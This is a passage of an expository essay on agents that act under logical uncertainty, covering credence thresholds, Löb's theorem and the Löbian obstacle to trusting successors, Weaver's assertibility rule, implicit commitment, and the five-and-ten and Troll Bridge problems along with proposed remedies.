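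The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a similar rule in science, where people demand a higher probability before accepting a hypothesis if accepting a false one would do more harm. In 1961, Henry Kyburg pointed out a problem with such rules. Logicians had assumed that someone who should believe each of two claims should also believe both together, but two claims can each meet a threshold that their conjunction does not. Suppose the action succeeds only if two unrelated claims are both true, and the agent has a credence of 0.95 in each. Her credence that both are true is 0.9025, which is just below the threshold. She should therefore apply the threshold to everything the action depends on, taken together.

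### When to stop looking for a proof

If someone could tell the agent for certain whether the claim is true, she would act only if it was. At a credence of 0.95, acting on that answer is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average, compared with 4.5 if she acts without knowing. A certain answer is therefore worth 5 to her.

A certain answer is worth 5 to her, all of it from the 5% chance of avoiding a loss of 100. She would act even without a proof, so she should look for a counterexample. If her credence were 0.8, she would not act without more information, and a certain answer would be worth 8. She should then look for a proof, because a refutation would not change her decision.

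Real searches can fail to prove a true claim. Suppose a month's work has a 30% chance of finding a proof if the claim is true, and cannot refute it if it is false. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.95 and finds nothing, her credence falls to 0.93. She would act whether or not she found a proof, so the search is worth nothing to her. If the search had an 80% chance of finding a proof, a failure would lower her credence to 0.79 and she would not act, so that search is worth 3.1.

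She should judge a research plan as a whole, because a month of work that has no value alone can have value when a second month follows. If each month has an independent 30% chance of success, two months have a 51% chance of at least one success, and failing in both would lower her credence to just below the threshold. The two months together are worth about 0.35. She should stop when no plan within her resources is likely enough to change her decision that it would be worth carrying out.

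She can follow this rule without knowing whether a proof exists. If the claim is independent of her axioms, she may never find that out, but each failed attempt makes it less likely that a proof is within her reach, and so gives her less reason to keep searching. If someone has shown that the claim is independent, she should stop at once or look for new axioms.

### Cryptography

Online payments rely on unproved mathematical assumptions. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only if finding the prime factors of a very large number takes too long to be practical, and nobody has proved that there is no fast method.

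A proof that factoring is hard in the usual theoretical sense would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that factoring is hard. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) gives P versus NP as an example of a question with good evidence on one side but clear room for mathematical doubt.

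A bank that waited for a proof before using encryption might wait forever. Waiting would also do harm, because the bank would have to send its customers' details unprotected or stop trading online. It therefore needs much less evidence to justify using encryption than it would if it could safely wait.

RSA also needs large prime numbers, which software usually finds with a probabilistic test. Brauer notes that such a test has a provable error rate, so a number that passes might still not be prime. In the common Miller–Rabin test, a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, and less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of passing 40 rounds. An engineer can stop when another round would reduce the risk too little to justify the computer time.

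There is no comparable figure for the hardness of factoring. The main evidence that it is hard is that many able people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Engineers can reduce the risk by combining two encryption schemes that rely on different assumptions, so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

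### Löb's theorem

Now consider a machine that may act only on proof. It controls a valve in a chemical plant, for example, and may open the valve only once it has proved in a system F that doing so is safe. This seems like a cautious rule, but it causes trouble when the machine reasons about proofs it has not seen. If it learns that F proves the valve is safe to open, it would like to conclude that the valve is safe to open. To do so, it needs the principle

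Prov(A) → A

where Prov(A) means "F proves A". If this holds for every sentence A, everything F proves is true, which is to say that F is sound.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if F proves Prov(A) → A, then F already proves A. The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about F:

- Checking: if F proves A, then F proves Prov(A), because F can verify the proof.
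- Combining: F proves that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, then so is B.
- Self-checking: F proves that if A is provable, then Prov(A) is provable too.

Suppose F proves Prov(A) → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H such that F proves H ↔ (Prov(H) → A).
2. By checking, F proves that "if H, then (Prov(H) → A)" is provable.
3. By combining, F proves Prov(H) → Prov(Prov(H) → A).
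4. By combining again, F proves Prov(H) → (Prov(Prov(H)) → Prov(A)).
5. By self-checking, F proves Prov(H) → Prov(Prov(H)). Together with step 4, this gives Prov(H) → Prov(A).
6. Since F proves Prov(A) → A, it also proves Prov(H) → A.
7. By step 1, this is equivalent to H, so F proves H.
8. By checking, F proves Prov(H).
9. From steps 6 and 8, F proves A.

H is a relative of "If this sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese", with "provable" in place of "true".

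If A is "0 = 1", then Prov(A) → A means that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, F can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a shorter argument that no consistent system proves the principle for every sentence. Suppose F proves it for its own Gödel sentence, G. Because G is equivalent to "G is not provable", F also proves that if G is provable, then G is false. F therefore proves that G is not provable. That is equivalent to G, so F proves G and, by checking, also proves that G is provable. F is then inconsistent. This argument uses only the diagonal lemma and checking, but it is weaker than Löb's theorem, which shows that F cannot prove the principle for any sentence it cannot prove.

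### Four things the machine cannot do

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes four situations in which a machine that needs a proof before it can act seems entitled to act but cannot. Weaver adapts most of them from a 2013 manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

The machine might build an assistant that reasons in the same system, F, and reports that it has proved A. The report establishes only that A is provable, so before the machine can act, it has to get the proof from the assistant and check every line, even though it knows that the check will succeed. Weaver calls this the problem of naturalistic trust.

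Reflective trust is a similar problem without the assistant. The machine may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, and even a method for writing out the proof of A, but that proof is too long for any computer to write. The machine can't act on the short proof alone.

Sometimes the condition for acting is that A(n) holds for every number n. The machine may be able to prove that each of the claims A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, yet be unable to prove that they all hold. Weaver calls this the problem of reflectively coherent trust, and shows that no consistent system of the usual kind avoids it. For such a system F, let A(n) be the claim that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in F. F can prove that every A(n) is provable, by considering two cases. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite check shows this, so A(n) is provable. If n is the code of such a proof, F is inconsistent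 and proves everything, including A(n). But if F also proved that every A(n) holds, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

Finally, the machine might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. A should be true in both cases, so it seems the machine should be free to act. This is disjunctive trust, a version of the problem that Cameron Freer suggested to Weaver.

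### Accepting "A is provable" as permission

The designers could change the machine's rule so that whenever a proof of A would permit an action, a proof of "A is provable" also permits it. The machine can then rely on its assistant and on proofs too long to write. The change doesn't help when the machine has proved only "A, or A is provable", because the rule requires a proof of one half or the other. It also doesn't help when each A(n) is provable, because there may be no single proof that they all hold.

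Telling the machine to ignore the words "is provable" wherever they occur would be the wrong fix. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Weaver points out that dropping "PA proves" from both clauses gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which implies that PA is inconsistent.

Even the simple change makes the machine more vulnerable to a bad axiom. Suppose its system is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this system, although its extra axiom is false. The system does not prove 0 = 1, but it proves that it proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it proves every statement, so the new rule would allow the machine to take any action.

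### Moving to a stronger system

The designers could instead give the machine a stronger system, F′, which is F plus the principle "if F proves A, then A" for every sentence A. The machine can then trust an assistant that reasons in F, rely on proofs in F that are too long to write out, and derive A from "A, or F proves A". To get from "F proves each A(n)" to "every A(n) holds", it needs the stronger principle that, for every n, if F proves A(n), then A(n) holds.

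But the machine now reasons in F′, and Löb's theorem applies to F′ too. If it gives its assistant the same upgrade, it can no longer trust the assistant. The designers can add the soundness of F′ to get F″, and keep going to build ever stronger systems, as Alan Turing did in 1939. A machine at any level can trust only those below it. In a line of successors, each machine therefore has to use a weaker system than the one that built it, and a line that starts ten levels up can have only ten successors. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) examines sequences in which each theory proves a soundness principle about the next.

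Adding a word for truth doesn't avoid the problem. If the word applies to sentences that contain it, the liar paradox can arise. If it applies only to sentences in the original language, the machine can't use it to justify proofs in the expanded one.

### Weaver's assertibility rule

Weaver's own solution uses assertibility, a weaker notion than truth. He calls a sentence assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, meaning a proof in the everyday sense of a conclusive argument, not a derivation in a particular system.

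Weaver's axioms allow the machine to infer from A that A is assertible. If "A or B" is assertible, then A is assertible or B is. If A(n) is assertible for every n, then so is the claim that A(n) holds for every n. But the machine may not assume in general that if A is assertible, then A holds. Weaver considers that principle circular because it endorses every justification, including any that rely on the principle itself. For a similar reason, he doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or not true.

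These restrictions prevent a new liar paradox. Let U be the sentence "U is not assertible". U implies that U is assertible, by the axiom that a claim implies its own assertibility. But U also implies that U is not assertible, so we can conclude not-U. If the machine could infer U from "U is assertible", it could show that U is not assertible. But that is U itself, so it would have proved both U and not-U. If it could assume that U is either assertible or not, it could show that a contradiction is assertible.

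Weaver adds the assertibility axioms to a system such as PA, along with an axiom that the other axioms are all assertible. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each step of a proof preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system lets us infer "A is assertible" from "A is provable", but not A itself.

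The designers then add a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This solves all four problems. If the assistant has proved A, or the machine knows that a long proof of A exists, A is assertible. If each A(n) is provable, each is assertible, and so is the claim that they all hold. If the machine proves "A, or A is provable", A is assertible in either case. The rule doesn't permit too much in the PA example, because "if A is assertible, then B is assertible" doesn't let the machine infer that "if A, then B" is assertible.

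One drawback is that the machine has to give up part of ordinary logic when it reasons about assertibility. The designers also need to be confident that the original axioms are true. Weaver proves that if they are, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, because if the designers start from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the machine again has permission to do anything.

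The solution is also less satisfactory if the assistant can act on its own, because the machine must approve in advance every decision the assistant might make, not just one reported proof. A machine that wants to rewrite its own program faces the same difficulty. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes agents that repeatedly create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, and calls their inability to prove that they can trust their successors the "Löbian obstacle".

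Weaver suggests allowing the second agent only to think, or limiting which parts of its program a machine may rewrite. He also gives a construction in which every agent can approve the next. An agent may act if it can prove that acting makes "the goal is achieved" assertible, or assertible that it is assertible, and so on up to some number of repetitions. Each agent's number is one lower than its predecessor's, so its standard looks slightly stricter and its predecessor can accept its decisions. The numbers never run out because the axioms do not give them definite values. Weaver admits that the construction is nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

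It is unclear how often anyone needs a proof. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, which invites researchers to work on such agents, would prefer to assume that some top level of the machine's learning algorithm stays fixed. This might make it easier to show that the machine will behave well, but it also limits how far the machine can improve itself.

### Replacing certainty with probability

The agent at the start of this section acted on a credence of 0.95 and didn't need a proof. She can treat Weaver's cases in the same way. In each, A follows if F is sound, so her credence in A should be at least as high as her credence that F is sound. If her credence that F is sound is 0.99, and acting gains 10 if A is true and loses 100 if A is false, as before, then the expected value of acting is at least 8.9.

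Löb's theorem does not stop her, because being 99% confident that F is sound is not the same as proving it in F. Her confidence has to come from evidence outside F, of the sort that supports a credence in F's consistency. Doubts can also accumulate. If she relies on a chain of ten machines, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, her confidence in the result drops to 0.904, which is below the threshold. If all the machines use F, doubt about F itself does not accumulate this way, because it is the same doubt for each machine.

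An agent who also reasons about her own credences cannot be both coherent and perfectly introspective, as the probabilistic liar π shows. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker rule that she can follow: if her credence in A is strictly between a and b, she is certain that it is strictly between a and b. They proved that some coherent set of credences satisfies this rule for every sentence in a language that can describe those credences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the work, announced it that year in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about truth.

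The rule gives π a credence of exactly one half. At any other credence, she would be certain which side of one half her credence was on, and the earlier contradiction would return. At exactly one half, she is certain that her credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around one half, but only 50% confident that it is below one half.

The proof shows that such credences exist but doesn't give a way to compute them. The rule also doesn't determine all of them. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, to analyse sentences such as "This sentence is probably true". If "probably" means with a credence above one half, the same reasoning rules out every credence except 0, one half and 1, but leaves all three possible.

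The agent also can't trust her credences completely. Let σ be a sentence that is true exactly when her credence in σ is below 0.95. The rule makes that credence exactly 0.95, but if she supposes that it is at least 0.95, she must conclude that σ is false. So she can't assume that whenever her credence in a claim is at least 0.95, the claim is at least 95% likely to be true. *Logical Induction* proves that its algorithm can approximately trust its own future credences.

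| Remedy | Assistant's proof | Proof too long to write | Each A(n) is provable | "A, or A is provable" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "A is provable" | Yes | Yes | No | No | A false axiom may permit anything |
| Use a stronger system | If the assistant uses the weaker one | If the proof is in the weaker one | With the stronger principle | If "provable" means in the weaker one | The machine can't trust the stronger system |
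| Use Weaver's assertibility rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker logic, and a false axiom may permit anything |
| Act on credence | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | Some risk of error, and no guarantee of complete self-trust |

### The knower paradox

A similar limit applies to knowledge, even when knowledge isn't tied to any one system, so letting the machine act on whatever it knows doesn't avoid the problem. Let K be the sentence "Nobody ever knows K". Suppose somebody knows K. What people know is true, so nobody ever knows K, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore, nobody ever knows K. But that is K, and we have just proved it, so we know K, which contradicts what we proved.

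The medieval philosopher Thomas Bradwardine discussed a version of this paradox, and David Kaplan and Richard Montague rediscovered it in 1960. The paradox relies on the principles that whatever anyone knows is true and that anyone who proves something knows it. The argument has the same form as Halbach's short argument about G, with "known" in place of "provable".

We can resolve the provability case by accepting that F does not prove "if A is provable, then A". The corresponding principle about knowledge, "if A is known, then A", is harder to give up because being true seems to be part of what "known" means. Some philosophers deny that we know this principle, and others doubt that proof always gives knowledge. Still others divide knowledge into levels, as Tarski did with truth, or change the logic.

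A machine that acts on knowledge seems to lose least by denying that proof always gives knowledge. It constantly needs to infer A from "my assistant knows A", but it can probably manage without knowing sentences like K.

### Does accepting a theory commit you to its consistency?

Mathematicians who rely on F normally assume that it is consistent. This assumption is the weakest of what logicians call reflection principles, which are statements that a system is sound, in whole or in part. The local principle consists of all sentences of the form "if F proves A, then A". The uniform principle extends this to statements about every number n. The global principle is the single sentence "everything F proves is true", which requires a word for truth.

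According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is also committed to some of these principles, even though the theory doesn't prove them. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) appeals to the thesis to justify adding the consistency of PA to PA. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) shows that such commitments include at least the uniform principle, given certain basic assumptions about them.

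Brauer defends the thesis for theories that are mathematically certain, by which he means there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. His example is Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of addition and multiplication to which Gödel's theorem still applies. To have mathematical grounds to doubt "if F proves A, then A", you would need a plausible situation in which F proves A but A is false. One of F's axioms would have to be false in that situation, so you would also have grounds to doubt the axioms. If the axioms are certain, you therefore have no mathematical grounds to doubt "if F proves A, then A". Brauer adds that you must be able to recognise a description of all the axioms as a description of things you accept. This matters for a theory such as PA, which has infinitely many axioms.

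If Brauer is right, whenever a theory is certain, the theory plus its local principle is also certain. The same then holds for the larger theory, and so on. It follows that nobody can be certain that a familiar list of axioms captures everything that is mathematically certain. Anyone who was certain of this could also be certain that the axioms are consistent, which the axioms don't prove.

The argument doesn't cover theories that are well supported but not certain. Brauer thinks extending it to such theories would require a sense of "justified" in which nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That seems too strict, because Gottlob Frege had thought carefully about his axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they were inconsistent.

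Leon Horsten and others make the weaker claim that anyone who uses a theory is entitled to assume its consistency, because their project makes no sense otherwise. Brauer objects to a purely practical version of this argument. An inconsistent theory could still be reliable in use if every proof of a contradiction in it were too long for anyone to write. And an assumption isn't more likely to be true because a project depends on it. People can also use a theory as a tool without believing it. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue that such people still have some commitments, but weaker ones.

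Walter Dean objects that some views of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. For example, Daniel Isaacson holds that PA has a special status that no stronger theory of arithmetic shares. Someone with this view seems able to accept PA without accepting that it is consistent. Dean's other example is William Tait's finitism, which accepts only what one can justify without assuming infinite collections. Brauer replies that a finitist can't recognise a description of the whole theory as something he accepts, so the thesis doesn't apply to him. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, though not a slightly weaker one. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* looks for a compromise, in which everyone who accepts a theory has certain basic commitments and any further commitments depend on why they accept it.

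Halbach worries that the thesis could commit people who accept a reasonable theory to a contradiction. The theory "PA plus 'PA is inconsistent'" is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, though few would call it reasonable. His more natural example starts with PA and adds the usual rules for truth, such as that a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not. These rules also apply to sentences that contain the word "true". Each later theory then adds the claim that everything the previous theory proves is true. At every finite stage, the theory proves only true statements of arithmetic, and so does the theory that combines all the finite stages. But adding that everything the combined theory proves is true makes it inconsistent.

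One could call the starting theory unreasonable, but Halbach asks what would make it so. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) requires a theory of truth to be provably consistent with its own reflection principles, which would at least reveal the trouble in advance. Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He thinks that people who accept a theory quickly add a theory of truth, or the assumption that some structure satisfies the axioms, then use this addition to sketch a proof of soundness and forget that they made it.

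This disagreement matters to an agent who is certain of each of F's axioms but only 99% confident that F is sound. Suppose an action gains 10 if A is true and loses 2,000 if A is false, so she needs to be about 99.5% confident in A to act. If she reads a proof of A in F, she becomes certain of A and acts, but if she only learns that such a proof exists, she may not act. If Brauer is right, and F is mathematically certain, she has no mathematical reason to treat the two cases differently. If Halbach is right, she can get from F's axioms to F's soundness only by adding something to F, such as a theory of truth, and she could be wrong about that too.

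## How to choose when the claim is about your own choice

An agent that compares two actions asks what will happen if it takes each one. It will take only one, so one of its questions is about something that won't happen. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. If someone is certain to stay home tonight, "if I go out, I will win the lottery" and "if I go out, lightning will strike me" are both true in this sense.

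In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. People rarely confuse this with the everyday meaning of "if", but an agent that judges its actions by proving such sentences can, especially if it can read its own program. Once it has proved that it will not take an action, it can also prove "if I take this action, then B" for any result B. Conditional probability doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it will not do A.

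### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how an agent can get a very easy choice wrong in this way. A program may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its only goal is money, and it keeps whatever it takes. It knows its own source code and how its surroundings work, and it follows this rule:

1. Search for a proof in F of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
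2. If the search finds one in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

One would expect the search to fail and the program to take the 10. In fact, if the search is long enough, the program takes the 5. Let M be the sentence "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". F can prove the following by examining the rule:

1. Suppose F proves M.
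2. Then the search finds a suitable proof, so the program takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of M is true.
4. It does not take the 10, so the second half of M is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if F proves M, then M.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if M is provable in this system, then M" also proves M. So F proves M, and the program finds a proof and takes the 5.

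M is true because the program never takes the 10, so F made no mistake in proving it. The error is in the rule, which treats M as a reason to prefer the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this spurious. More running time doesn't help, because the program finds the proof only if it runs for long enough.

The result depends partly on the order of the search. A program that checks the shortest proofs first and acts on the first complete comparison it finds will take the 10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the surroundings are so complicated that it takes a long proof to show what the 10 would bring, the search will reach a spurious proof first, since a spurious proof doesn't have to work that out. Someone else could also supply the spurious proof, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent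 of this kind would still act on it.

### Repairs that don't work

The same reasoning can go wrong even when a program lacks perfect knowledge of itself. A real machine can't be certain that its hardware will work, but if it is 95% sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem, the error can still occur within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible estimates. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane at the time. If that is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

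Experience doesn't correct the error either, because the agent never tries the other action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor, which gets its probabilities from simulated traders. In the example, one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the 10 would turn out badly. The bet is void unless the agent takes the 10, and the bet keeps the agent from doing so. The trader therefore never loses money and can make the same bet in every round.

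Another idea is to trust shorter proofs over longer ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this gives the wrong answer. A short proof shows that an action leads to a bad result, while every proof that the action leads to the good result is much longer.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent reason about a different program, constructed to take the 10, instead of about itself. That program gets 10 whatever the original program does. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but it separates the agent's action from everything else that depends on its program. If another machine is running a copy of the agent, the agent also needs to know what the copy will do, and reasoning about the constructed program may not reveal that.

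### Doing what you can prove you won't do

The argument about M works only if the program acts on the proof it finds. A reply in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that proving you will take the 5 is not the same as taking it. A program could be written to take the 10 if it ever proves that it will take the 5.

An agent that follows the chicken rule immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. If F is consistent, such an agent can never prove in advance that it will not take a given action. If it did, it would take the action, and F could verify that it had, so F would prove both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't.

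The chicken rule removes the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. F easily proves that if the program takes the 10, it gets 10. If F also proved M, it would prove that the program does not take the 10. The rule would then make the program take it, and M would be false. Step 5 of the argument therefore fails, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

An agent that follows the rule never expects to carry out the threat. But if F is inconsistent, it proves that the agent will take no action, and the rule makes the agent take whichever forbidden action it checks first.

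### Troll Bridge

In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a river, and its reasons for acting affect what happens. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading across is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and that outcome is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent.

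The agent takes the action with the best result it can prove in PA. It can prove that wading is worth 0, so it will cross only if it can prove that crossing is worth 10. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves T, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10. Together with T, this means PA proves that the agent does not cross.
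3. PA can also verify the agent's search, so PA proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves T, then T.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves T, and the agent wades.

An agent that acts only on proof could not have crossed anyway, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Oddly, the agent is certain the bridge would explode, although PA is almost certainly consistent.

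The version with probabilities is worse. This agent is certain of everything PA proves. It follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action that it gives credence 0 of taking. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its credence in crossing was 0.

Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Since the agent was certain that crossing was worse than wading, only the chicken rule could have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing brings −10, so the agent wades.

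If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it doesn't make this calculation, because the proof has made it certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a value of only −0.000001. An agent that is not logically omniscient will do the same once it finds the proof, if it accepts the proofs it finds. Demski claims that a learning agent might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop.

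So using probabilities avoids only some of the problems raised by Löb's theorem. It does remove the obstacle to trusting one's successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this, and sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Is it a mistake to refuse?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the first agent's reasoning is sane because, if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that PA was consistent. But PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the bridge explodes.

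Demski compares this to a chess player who can win in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that she should not make the move, because only poor players endanger their queens and a poor player would spoil the win. Demski concedes that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence that one will play badly afterwards, but he rejects circular reasoning in which the move looks foolish only because of the bad play it is supposed to predict.

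Another commenter argues that someone who watches the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because an agent with that program crosses only if something has gone wrong, but that the agent itself should not use this inference to decide. *A Counterexample* gives a similar diagnosis of an earlier form of the problem. The argument starts from an assumed action and works backwards to its cause, which is valid logic but doesn't show what the action would bring about.

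Some defenders of the proof-based agent reply that it can reasonably treat its action as controlling whether PA is consistent. Demski thinks the verdict on that agent depends almost entirely on whether one accepts this reply. The case against the probabilistic agent is stronger, because that agent can take a calculated risk. If PA is consistent, an agent that ignored the proof and crossed because the odds were good would get 10.

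Ignoring the proof is harder than it sounds. One commenter suggests having the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski objects that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its other opinions became reliable.

Demski prefers a remedy that he describes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). The agent keeps its estimate of what an action would bring about separate from its conditional probabilities, and learns that estimate from experience. Demski argues that the two should agree in situations the agent actually meets, because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the difference. But they may disagree in the imaginary situation where PA has proved that crossing is bad. There the agent could still expect 10 from crossing, cross, and get 10, so the Löb argument fails at the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent has no good reason to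 cross".

A critic worried that an agent could know of a proof and still act on an estimate that contradicts it. Demski replied that the agent would never see such a proof, because the argument for it no longer works. He had not yet constructed such an agent.

### Exploring occasionally

An agent can find out what an action does by sometimes taking it at random. If the program in the five-and-ten problem takes each bill at random in 1% of rounds, it will learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. Garrabrant states that his logical inductor then converges to taking the $10 in all but a small share of rounds. Taking the $5 in 1% of rounds would cost it an average of $0.05 a round.

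The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule: if the agent is too sure of its action, it takes a different one. This is close to the chicken rule, so a troll can punish the agent in the same way, by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore.

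Exploration is also dangerous if some action is catastrophic, because an agent that keeps exploring will eventually take it. Even when every action is safe, the agent can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose employers can predict whether a security guard is the kind of person who steals. A single random theft might go unpunished, because nobody could have foreseen it. But if he concludes that stealing is profitable and starts doing it regularly, nobody will hire him.

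Garrabrant gives a similar example with the two bills, in which the agent also receives a large reward for being predicted to take the 5. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predicted probability that it will take the 5. The prediction doesn't change when the agent explores, because the predictor can't foresee the exploration either. So the 10 always seems worth $5 more. An agent that takes each bill at random in 1% of rounds and otherwise takes the 10 makes about $11 a round, while one that otherwise takes the 5 makes about $104.

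### Learning which promises come true

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what would follow from an action the agent doesn't take. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards from 0 to 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward.

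A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards from those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

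An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis has money and can bid up to the reward it promises or the money it has, whichever is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time, but the total grows without limit, so the agent never permanently rules out a hypothesis.

The agent has no trouble with the five-and-ten problem if the rewards are rescaled to 0.5 and 1. Following a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 1 always yields the promised reward, so the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. A proof like M has no special authority, because any hypothesis that relies on it must outbid this one.

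Oesterheld and colleagues use a harder example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5. A risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew its choice in advance, and always took the option it knew to be better, would contradict itself. If it knew it would choose the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1, so it would choose the risky one. If it knew it would choose the risky option, that option would be worth 0, so it would choose the safe one.

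The learning agent settles on the safe option because the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 0.5" always predicts its reward correctly, while a hypothesis that recommends the risky option loses its whole bid every time it wins the bidding. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance under which the first hypothesis on the list would receive 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. This adds up to about 14 over a million rounds, so if the first hypothesis recommended the risky option and had to bid more than 0.5 to win, it could win at most about 30 times in those rounds.

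They prove that if one option in each decision can be efficiently shown to pay at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those amounts in the long run. The agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit. It also learns to treat remote digits of π as random if no fast method predicts them, so it prefers a certain 0.6 to a ticket that pays the value of a remote binary digit.

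The guarantee doesn't cover any single decision. The agent may bet badly on the first thousand digits, and the theory doesn't give odds for Goldbach's conjecture today. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. It considers only the present reward, so it ignores the effect of a choice on later decisions.

Another objection is that the agent regrets every round of the adversarial offer, because it took 0.5 when the other option, by its terms, would have paid 1. Standard learning methods avoid this regret by choosing at random. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality requires this, because minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards the agent actually gets.

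### An oracle that may answer at random

Some agents need to predict others who are predicting them. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles for this in 2015. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a precise definition, in which each question is whether a program that outputs 0 or 1 will output 1 on a given input with a probability above a threshold p. The program may itself use the oracle.

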